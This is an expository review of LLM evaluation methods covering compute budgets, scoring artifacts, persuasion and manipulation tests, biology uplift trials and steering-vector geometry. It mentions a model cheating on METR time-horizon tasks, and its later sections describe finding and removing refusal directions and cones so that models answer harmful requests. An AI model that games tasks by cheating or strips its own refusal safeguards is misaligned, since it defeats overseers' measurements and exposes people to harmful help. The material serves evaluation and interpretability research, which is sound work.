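In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI held the scaffold constant and varied the computing budget. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each model could use millions of tokens on a task, and when its record grew too long, the software replaced older parts with a summary. The model could also submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs it was told whether each answer was right, and in the rest it received only an acknowledgement.

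The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the largest in the study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
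| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The rows are hard to compare because the budget rose about 600-fold on HealthBench but only by little more than a third on TerminalBench. HealthBench scores barely moved, while TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six models when the budget ran out. The spread across models matters more for the ranking. On the first two benchmarks, this spread is nearly as large as the average gain, so extra computing helped some models far more than others. However, FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points there equals between one and two tasks.

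Newer models gained more from extra tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and a set of 71 hacking tasks that AISI had run earlier on ten models. McFadyen and colleagues measured this by how steeply each model's score rose with its token budget once it had begun to solve tasks. On the other three benchmarks, this slope had little relation to release date. The newer models' advantage came mostly from solving tasks that older models could not solve and from succeeding more consistently. Testing with a low budget therefore understates progress on hacking, because the gap between old and new models widens as the budget grows.

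### Do the curves cross?

A score-against-budget curve shows the share of tasks a model solves within each token budget. If two models' curves cross, which model ranks higher depends on the budget. McFadyen and colleagues report rank correlations that imply some of these curves cross.

They used Kendall's *τ*, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. On TerminalBench, the newer model scored higher at the largest budget in 14 of the 15 pairs formed by the six models, so *τ* between release date and score was 13/15, or 0.867. The newer model first passed 5 per cent at a smaller budget in 11 pairs and at a larger one in four, so *τ* between release date and that budget was −7/15, or −0.467.

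In those four pairs, the older model was ahead when it passed 5 per cent. The newer model finished behind in at most one of them, so at least three pairs of curves must cross. The same reasoning gives at least four crossings on FrontierMath and at least two on Humanity's Last Exam. On the hacking tasks, ten models form 45 pairs, with at least 12 crossings among them, allowing for a tie. We can't tell from the correlations whether any curves cross on SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench.

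These crossings may matter little in practice. Five per cent of 71 hacking tasks is fewer than four, so an older model's early lead could rest on one or two easy tasks or on luck. At the largest budget, the hacking scores followed release order almost perfectly (*τ* = 0.944). An evaluator with a very small budget could still rank an older model above a newer and more capable one. The correlations describe only the two ends of the curves, so it is harder to tell how large a budget must be before the order settles.

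All ten models' hacking scores were still rising at the largest budget, 50 million tokens, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase, so we don't know how high they could go. In AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Five models had up to 100 million tokens each, and three were still improving at the end. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the attack. A budget small enough to stop every model in the early steps would have hidden much of the difference between them. Each model made only five attempts at this single scenario, so the exact scores are less certain than the contrast between those two models.

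How an evaluator divides the computing budget also affects the comparison between models. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Ten short runs raised the average score from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63 to 65 per cent on FrontierMath. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs, while the other three did not. Dividing the budget therefore tends to narrow the lead of newer models, which seem to benefit more from a single long run.

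### When the scoring changes instead

Scoring effects are easy to mistake for the effects of scaffolds and budgets, which change what a model does rather than how evaluators count it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested commercial agent frameworks and found a 48-point difference between two of them on a test of factual knowledge. The scoring program had been reading the pronoun "I" at the start of long answers as a choice of option I. This affected only one framework, because the other produced single letters. Correcting the error reduced the difference to 15 points.

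McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. Counting any correct submission suits hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. Someone asking for medical advice can't pick out the best of several answers as easily, and the stricter rules lowered HealthBench scores the most.

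Changing the answer format can also reorder models, although it usually changes the scoring method too. On 70 sycophancy questions in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57 per cent of the time in multiple-choice form, compared with 42 per cent for Opus 4.6. When the models wrote their own answers and another model graded them, Opus 4.6 resisted 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 60 per cent. The reversal could be due to the format, the grader or both.

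In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR called none of the three robust. The rule for counting cheating affects only models that cheat, so it alone could decide which of two models ranks higher if one cheats often and the other never does.

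## Do different tests of persuasion or of biological risk agree?

Studies of persuasion and biological risk differ in their scoring rules, their tasks, and sometimes who does the prompting. If two of these studies rank models differently, the cause may be the task, the scorer, or a model's unwillingness to do what one of the tests requires. Better elicitation could remove only the last of these causes.

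### Nine tests of persuasion

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models commit to assessing. To find out whether existing persuasion tests agree, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. The models ranged from the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B to frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All nine tests elicit persuasion by prompting. GPT-4.1-mini played the listener and GPT-4o the judge in tests that required those roles.

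The table shows how each test's ranking of the models correlates with the average ranking from the other eight tests and with general ability. The study measured general ability with two benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score records | Correlation with other tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
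| Subjective Opinion | Win a listener over to a debatable claim | Change in the listener's stated support | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | Wins against a text by GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rating by a program trained on human judgements | 0.54 | 0.58 |
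| Benign Request | Talk a resistant listener into something harmless | A judge's rating of the attempt | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get a listener to say a secret word without noticing | Share of games won | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | Dollars donated | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince a listener of a factual falsehood | Share of false answers adopted | −0.37 | −0.57 |
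| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Shift in the other debaters' answers | 0.39 | – |

Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another, so an evaluator who ran only one test could have called it the most or the least persuasive of the fifteen models, depending on the test.

Noise explains little of the disagreement between the tests. Eight of the nine tests had split-half reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Dementaviciute and colleagues left the ninth, Mislead Debate, out of most of the analysis because its reliability was only 0.74. Among the other eight, the mean Spearman correlation between two tests was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. Two tests this reliable would correlate at 0.86 or more if they measured the same thing. Correcting for noise raised the mean only to 0.29, far below the 0.7 that the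 researchers use as a common reference for two measures of the same quality.

The participation ratio gives a rough count of dimensions. If all eight tests correlated at exactly 0.25, the ratio would be 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.0625), or about 5.6, and uneven correlations with the same average can only lower it. The five tests that ask for honest argument (the first five in the table) correlate with one another at 0.56 on average, and the remaining pairs hardly correlate, so the ratio is at most about 4.5. If all eight tests measured one capability with these reliabilities, it would be 1.3 or less. The figure of 5.6 is not informative by itself, because chance correlations among fifteen models would give eight unrelated tests a ratio of about 5.3.

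### When a model declines the task

All nine tests instruct the model to persuade, so a low score can mean that the model persuaded poorly or that it refused. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero, which reflects what users get from the model. When they excluded refused and empty attempts, the mean correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Refusals therefore lowered the mean correlation by about a quarter, but excluding them closed only about an eighth of the gap to a perfect correlation.

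Nearly all of that effect came from two models on two tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and that single score accounts for more than half of the rise. Most of the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every time. A different choice of models could easily have made the effect of refusals much larger or smaller.

Models also declined in ways that an automatic search for refusals would miss. In False Claim, the model has to write misleading evidence for a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the falsehood in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. Counting both refusals and corrections, the share of responses that declined the task ranged from 12 per cent for EXAONE-4.0.1-32B to 84 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. Models that declined more often scored lower (rank correlation −0.81), so the test ranked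 models mostly by their willingness to write the misleading evidence.

The ranking changed when the researchers counted only the paragraphs that actually supported the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded 91 per cent of the time, against a median of 63 per cent, and False Claim's mean correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. Since False Claim is in 7 of the 28 pairs of tests, this change alone would raise the overall mean correlation from 0.25 to roughly 0.41.

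The corrected ranking also has a weakness, because it leaves out the paragraphs that a model refused to write. Claude Fable 5.1 supported the claim in only about 210 of 1,320 attempts, and those may have been the cases in which the falsehood was most plausible or least harmful. Comparing helpful-only versions of the models would be fairer. For an attacker who can train refusals away, the corrected score is still a much better guide than the original one, which would place some of the most dangerous models near the bottom.

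### General ability, argument and manipulation

Agreement between two persuasion tests can also come from general ability. Subjective Opinion ranks the models almost exactly as the ability score does, and its ranking is closer to that score's than to any other persuasion test's. Removing the part of each ranking that general ability predicts lowered the mean correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.15. Correlations for individual pairs changed more, some rising and others falling. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlated at 0.56 before the adjustment and at −0.01 after it, so general ability accounts for all their agreement. The correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat rose from −0.11 to 0.39. This happened because more capable models declined to support false claims more often, which had hidden what the two tests had in common.

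Basic skills also seem to matter when the listeners are people. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a human study in which larger models' advantage in persuasion mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as staying on topic.

The clearest pattern among the eight reliable tests is the division between honest argument and manipulation. The three manipulation tests (MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim) correlate at 0.03 with one another and at 0.06 with the other five. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

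The results of these eight tests give little reason to believe that arguing and manipulating are separate abilities. Tests of the same type correlated more strongly than tests of different types by 0.40, but this difference fell to 0.13 after removing general ability and to 0.16 after excluding refusals. A common ability, combined with differences in which requests each model refuses, could produce much of the same pattern. A permutation test of this division into groups of five and three gave a *p*-value of 0.036 (2 of 56 possible divisions), but the researchers tried eighteen groupings, and correcting for this raised the *p*-value to 0.39.

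### Fifteen models and an artificial listener

With fifteen models, the interval around the mean correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so strong agreement is very unlikely but moderate agreement is possible. The mean was 0.35 among the ten smaller or older models that the researchers ran themselves and 0.00 among the five frontier models. If that difference is real, the tests agree mainly on which models are weak, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to release a strong one. However, a rank correlation over five models has a standard error of about 0.5, and refusals were concentrated among the frontier models, so the zero is weak evidence by itself.

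Using the same listener and judge in every test should make the tests agree more, so it probably didn't cause the disagreement. It could still obscure the order of the strongest models, because a listener that is persuaded by any competent argument can't distinguish a good persuader from an excellent one. The high reliabilities don't rule this out, because they were calculated across all fifteen models and may mostly reflect the gap between weak and strong models. When the researchers replaced the listener with a Claude model on two tests, the new rankings correlated with the old at 0.77 and 0.83.

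Neither listener was a person, so nobody knows whether the nine tests would disagree with each other as much if the listeners were people, or which test would best predict whom people find persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues could compare their judge with human verdicts on only one test, Rationale, where the two agreed 77 per cent of the time.

The researchers also had to adapt the tests, and small changes can greatly affect how the models rank. They limited messages in Mislead Debate to 512 tokens, and the rankings with and without that limit correlated at only 0.21. A single test may also combine different measurements. Reduce Meat uses one simulated person who is easy to persuade and one who is hard to persuade, and the model rankings for the two are somewhat opposite (a correlation of −0.30).

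Zaman and colleagues tested six models in six situations where a model could manipulate someone, and found a mean correlation of 0.055 across the situations. They measured how often the models manipulated, which is a propensity, so the low correlation does not show that the models' ability to manipulate varies as much.

### Safety benchmarks with the same label

Persuasion could be an unusually vague concept, so it helps to look at a wider set of tests. Desai and colleagues collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and gave the same label to benchmarks whose makers claimed to measure much the same thing. They dropped four benchmarks on which too many models scored near the top and four whose results depended on answer format. Among the remaining 48, benchmarks that shared a capability label, such as reasoning or knowledge, consistently agreed with each other, but safety benchmarks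 that shared a label often didn't. For refusal, social bias and recognising unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was often near zero or negative.

For each pair of benchmarks, they also compared two statistical models of the answers to individual questions. One gave each AI model a single ability across both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They measured how well each statistical model told right answers from wrong ones on data it had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved this score by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The larger gain for safety benchmarks fits the correlations, though both gains are small.

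A reasoning benchmark often correlates as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks, so general ability may explain why reasoning benchmarks agree with each other.

How a benchmark collects and scores answers mattered more than its label. Desai and colleagues distinguished multiple choice, written answers that a program matches to a key, and written answers that another model grades. In a regression across pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a label. When they only distinguished grading by a model from everything else, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and the label no longer helped. One multiple-choice test of refusal resembled multiple-choice tests of other things more than it resembled other tests of refusal. In the persuasion study, by contrast, the type of scorer explained little, but eight tests are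 too few to rule out an effect.

Prompting also had an effect. Fourteen of the benchmarks are in HELM, an older collection of results whose prompts included worked examples, while those of Desai and colleagues did not. On the four benchmarks that Desai and colleagues dropped for format problems, their rankings correlated with HELM's at only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. However, the two collections had only three models in common. The instructions for bAbI, one of the four dropped benchmarks, required a one-word answer, but 52 of its questions needed two words, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

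Refusal could make an overall safety score especially misleading. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a benchmark that scores models on refusing harmful requests ranks them in roughly the opposite order to one that scores them on answering harmless requests. Averaging the two scores could give the same result for a model that refuses nearly everything and one that refuses almost nothing.

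These results are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. WMDP is the only test of hazardous knowledge in the collection, and Desai and colleagues group it under "unsafe behavior" with a test of sycophancy and a set of questions about risky conduct by advanced AI. Disagreement among the tests in that group would not show whether two tests of hazardous biology agree. Che and colleagues found more direct evidence, a moderate correlation between WMDP-Bio and AISI's biology test.

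### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

By early 2025, models were beating experts on written biology tests. On virology troubleshooting questions, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of specialists in their own fields, according to METR (2026). Two later studies tested whether such models help people who know little biology, one with on-screen tasks and the other with laboratory work. Both used models from about mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

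Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific background worked on the written questions, and 47 with programming experience worked on longer tasks that involved coding. Access to language models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The reported figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is nearer 3.4. On the virology test, novices scored 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent with only the internet, while experts scored 22 per cent.

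The benefit was much harder to find in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

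Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the others (*p* = 0.059). They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

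### How a high score and no significant benefit can both be right

One reason is that a written test and a laboratory trial measure different things. Suppose that each of three tasks requires both correct instructions and adequate laboratory skill, and that a model raises the chance of having correct instructions from 60 to 90 per cent. If a novice's skill is adequate 40 per cent of the time, success on one task rises from 24 to 36 per cent. The chance of completing all three, if they are independent, rises from 1.4 to 4.7 per cent. In groups the size of those in the trial, one person would complete all three tasks without the model and three or four would with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

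The real trial had the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them, and outside forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore good evidence against the large effect many experts expected, but poor evidence that models gave no help.

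Low statistical power can't explain the whole gap between the studies, because enough participants succeeded at growing cells to measure the effect fairly well. Language models multiplied the odds of success at that task by about 1.8, compared with 4.16 in the on-screen study. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as keeping cultures sterile better from a demonstration than from text.

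A trial also compares the model with the other resources people can use, whereas a test score doesn't. If good instructions are already on the internet, a model that knows them perfectly adds little. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on one virology benchmark, where everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices with models scored 53 per cent and those without scored 58 per cent, a difference the study does not treat as meaningful.

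The person using the model is also part of the elicitation. One of the trial's organisers wrote in a METR post that such a trial measures the model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. However, Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at growing cells, so using the model more may not have helped. In computer-based tests, models working alone often beat the novices they were assisting. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49 per cent alone and novices using them scored 25 per cent, even though some of those novices had experience in prompting or evaluating models.

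Testing with novices also exposed mistakes in the models' answers, which frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have noticed the errors and asked again, so the same model could help an expert considerably more than the trial suggests. The models' safety classifiers were off, so refusal is a less likely explanation here than in the persuasion study.

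Neither result can replace the other in a decision about safeguards. A written test comes closer to measuring what a skilled user could obtain, while the trial comes closer to measuring what a beginner would obtain in eight weeks with a laboratory and materials provided. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because better tools built around the models could make them more useful. The trial also cannot show whether knowledge tests rank models correctly. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so the trial gave one result for the whole group of models rather than a score for each.

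In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters gave noticeably more similar estimates of biological risk after learning the trial's results. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, which alone could have brought their estimates closer together.

No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026. Developers released four new frontier models while the existing trial was running. In its post, METR proposes running a new trial about every six months and testing each model's knowledge between trials. The existing trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. According to the post, the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well.

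## How is the spread of steering directions for one capability measured?

Comparing elicitation methods by their scores requires many models. Researchers can also compare the methods within a single model by checking whether they push its activations in the same direction. If they do, that would be some evidence that the methods use the same mechanism. Most of this research is about refusal, emotions and character traits, and very little is about dangerous capabilities.

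### Two ways to obtain a direction

A model's activations for one token at one layer are *d* numbers, which mark a point in that layer's *d*-dimensional activation space. A steering vector is an arrow in this space. In the Qwen 2.5 family, *d* is 1,536 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 for one with 14 billion.

The simpler way to obtain a direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts and subtract the averages:

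*v* = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts with its opposite.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. Each story was matched with one from the opposite side that had the same characters and setting, so that the subtraction would cancel most of what the two sides shared.

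The direction depends on which examples are contrasted. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that contrasting calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, largely gives a general direction from bad feelings to good ones. Contrasting calm with anxiety gives a more specific direction. An evaluator looking for a hacking direction could contrast hacking tasks with other tasks, or successful hacking attempts with failed ones, and these two contrasts would probably give different directions.

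The other way is to start from a random vector and adjust it by gradient descent until it has the desired effect on the model's behaviour. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used this method to look for directions that control refusal. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it, which means subtracting from every activation the part that lies along the direction, had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Removing either kind of direction lowered the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but the drop was 40 per cent smaller on average for the optimised directions than for differences of averages.

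### What a cosine means

The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is their cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The comparison makes sense only within one layer of one model. Even there it can mislead if one method steers at a single layer and another at all of them. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that single-layer vectors for sycophancy were nearly perpendicular to all-layer ones, as one would expect when a method can divide its effect among the layers.

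Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The squared cosines between a vector and *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/*d*, and a typical cosine is about 1/√*d* in size. That is 0.026 for 1,536 dimensions and 0.014 for 5,120. A cosine of 0.1 is about four times the typical chance value in the smaller model and seven times in the larger.

Similarity above chance is weak evidence that two directions are related, however, because directions for unrelated concepts also tend to be somewhat similar. Among Scherbakov and colleagues' concepts, random groups had an average cosine of about 0.07, and the median cosine between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163. Two supposed hacking directions with a cosine of 0.1 might therefore be no more similar than directions for two arbitrary concepts. Shared source material can also make directions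 look alike. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions in a speech model to the use of the same speakers' voices.

At the other end of the scale, two estimates of the same direction rarely reach a cosine of 1, because each is an average over a limited sample. As with test scores, researchers can estimate the ceiling from two halves of the data, here by taking the cosine between the halves' directions. This understates the reliability of the full sample, which has half as much noise. If the true direction contributes *S* to the squared length of a half-sample vector and noise contributes *N*, the halves agree at about *r* = *S* / (*S* + *N*). Two full samples would agree at *S* / (*S* + *N*/2), which equals

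*r*(full) = 2*r* / (1 + *r*).

The Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to correlations, estimates the reliability of the full sample from the agreement between its two halves. If the halves have a cosine of 0.6, the full-sample reliability is 0.75. Its square root, 0.87, estimates the cosine between the full-sample direction and the true one. If two methods each have a full-sample reliability of 0.75, the expected cosine between their measured directions is at most about 0.75, even if their true directions are identical. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.6 by 0.75 therefore suggests a true cosine of 0.8.

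The October 2026 data fit the formula well. Vectors from 250 stories per side agreed at 0.988 to 0.990. From those values, the formula predicts agreement of 0.994 to 0.995 with 500 stories, which is exactly what Scherbakov and colleagues measured. Vectors from only 8 stories agreed at 0.39 to 0.47, although they already distinguished new stories fairly well. An evaluator who compared two elicitation methods using 8 examples each could easily mistake this noise for a real difference between the methods.

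Scherbakov and colleagues checked whether similar concepts had distinct directions. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943. They measured how well each concept's directions from two halves of the stories agreed, and used a split-half correction to estimate the agreement for the full set. They compared this estimate with the concept's cosine to its nearest neighbour, which they calculated between different halves of the data so that shared noise could not inflate it. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so even directions as close as those for warmth and empathy were distinguishable.

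The speech model did much worse on a similar check. Its direction for anger, computed from one half of the speakers, had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half and 0.60 with the surprise direction. The two emotions were therefore almost indistinguishable, although 0.60 alone would suggest only moderate similarity. For sadness, the cosine between the two halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* reports that the size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not.

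As with scores, a random split misses anything that affects both halves alike. Two language models had written the stories. When Scherbakov and colleagues computed one vector from each writer's stories, the median cosine was only about 0.87. Sampling noise cannot explain the drop from 0.99, so the writer's style must have affected the direction.

### The effective dimension of a set

With more than two directions, the participation ratio can summarise all the pairwise cosines, using the earlier formula with cosines in place of correlations. Eleven unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5 have an effective dimension of 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.25), or about 3.1. The effective dimension would be about 1.2 if the cosines were 0.9, and 10 if they were 0.1.

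Chance similarity barely affects the ratio, which is 10.98 for eleven random directions in 5,120 dimensions. Noise affects it much more. If eleven researchers each estimated the same direction from 8 stories, their vectors would have cosines of about 0.43 and a ratio of 3.9. That is higher than the ratio for the eleven vectors with cosines of 0.5, even though the researchers were all estimating a single direction.

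The result also depends on whether one first subtracts the average vector from each vector. In the example with cosines of 0.5, this removes the direction the eleven vectors share and leaves equal spread in ten dimensions, so the ratio rises from 3.1 to 10. Schaeffer and colleagues subtract the average and note that their figures therefore describe the shape of the spread, not the shared direction. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) subtracts it for activations but not for weights. A test of whether elicitation methods share a direction should leave the average in.

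Taken together, Scherbakov and colleagues' 1,036 Qwen vectors have a ratio of 10.3, but it takes more than ten directions to describe the whole set. Six directions account for 64 per cent of the total squared length, and 46 are needed to reach 90 per cent. The largest accounts for 24 per cent and runs roughly from bad to good, with exploitation and sabotage at one end and trust and collaboration at the other. Two concepts could therefore have similar directions simply because both are desirable.

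Confusingly, the same paper also uses the name "participation ratio" for a property of one vector, the number of coordinates it effectively occupies:

*PR*(*v*) = (Σ*v*(*i*)²)² / Σ*v*(*i*)⁴.

A vector with two equal coordinates and zeros elsewhere scores 2. The concept vectors typically scored in the hundreds, but each is a single direction, so the score does not measure how many directions a capability has.

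### Subspaces and cones

Some methods produce several directions for one behaviour. All the weighted sums of these directions form a subspace, such as a plane, and principal angles measure how much two such subspaces overlap. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of matrices *A* and *B* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of *A*ᵀ*B* are the cosines of the principal angles.

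*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) averages the squared cosines into an overlap score from 0 to 1, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines themselves. With either method, subspaces that overlap in different ways can have the same average. For example, two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have cosines of 1 and 0, while two planes tilted by 45 degrees in both directions share no line and have cosines of 0.71 and 0.71. The overlap score is 0.5 for both pairs.

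Both papers compare their results with random subspaces. This baseline matters especially for the first angle, because searching for the closest pair of directions finds some similarity by chance. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 5,120 dimensions, the mean squared cosine is about 0.003, but the largest cosine is about 0.1.

A subspace is a poor fit for a behaviour such as refusal because it contains the opposite of every direction in it. Adding a vector may make a model refuse more, while adding its opposite makes it refuse less. A cone excludes these opposites by allowing only sums of its edge vectors with weights of zero or more. In three dimensions, a cone with three perpendicular edges is shaped like the corner of a room.

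Wollschläger and colleagues looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal. They started with a few random directions as a cone's edges and repeatedly adjusted them to meet the same requirements as for a single direction. They tested directions sampled evenly from the space between the edges, as well as the edges themselves, because those tend to fail first. After each adjustment, they made the edges perpendicular again so that they could not converge on one direction.

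To test a finished cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured how often removing each one made the model answer harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. This happened faster in smaller Qwen models, perhaps because smaller activation spaces have less room for distinct directions.

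The directions in a cone were also partly complementary. With Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions and picked the most effective one for each request. With small samples, this worked better than picking the best of the same number of answers sampled with a single direction. The advantage disappeared with larger samples, and adding dimensions to the cone beyond the fourth did not help.

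Researchers who find different spreads may have sampled the same cone of steering directions in different ways. Two directions sampled evenly from a five-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges have an average cosine of about 0.7. Eleven directions sampled this way would have a participation ratio of about 1.8, while the five edges alone have a ratio of 5.

Because the training process forced the edges apart, the experiment shows that such cones exist but doesn't show that ordinary training or prompting spreads refusal evenly across them. Wollschläger and colleagues also used the difference-of-averages direction to generate the target answers and kept the same targets throughout, which may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They note that other regions of activation space could also control refusal.

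### Perpendicular directions can interact

Removing a direction *u* from an activation leaves the component along any perpendicular direction *w* unchanged. This holds only at the point of removal, because later layers compute new activations from what remains. If a later layer adds to the component along *w* whenever *u* is present, removing *u* also reduces that component.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-of-averages direction. Using 128 harmful requests, they then removed one of the two and tracked the cosine between the activations and the other direction across the layers. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

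They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions *u* and *w* meet it if, at every layer, removing either one does not change the cosine between the other and the activations. They added a penalty for such changes to the optimisation and still found several refusal directions, each approximately independent of the earlier ones and of the difference of averages. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the last, but they were still much more effective than random directions.

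In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions at once had a greater effect, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-of-averages direction. Removing several difference-of-averages directions from different layers did not increase the effect. These results, from one small model, support the claim that the independent directions act on different parts of the refusal mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues checked independence only at the last token of harmful requests, so the directions might still interact elsewhere.

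### When a steering vector works reliably

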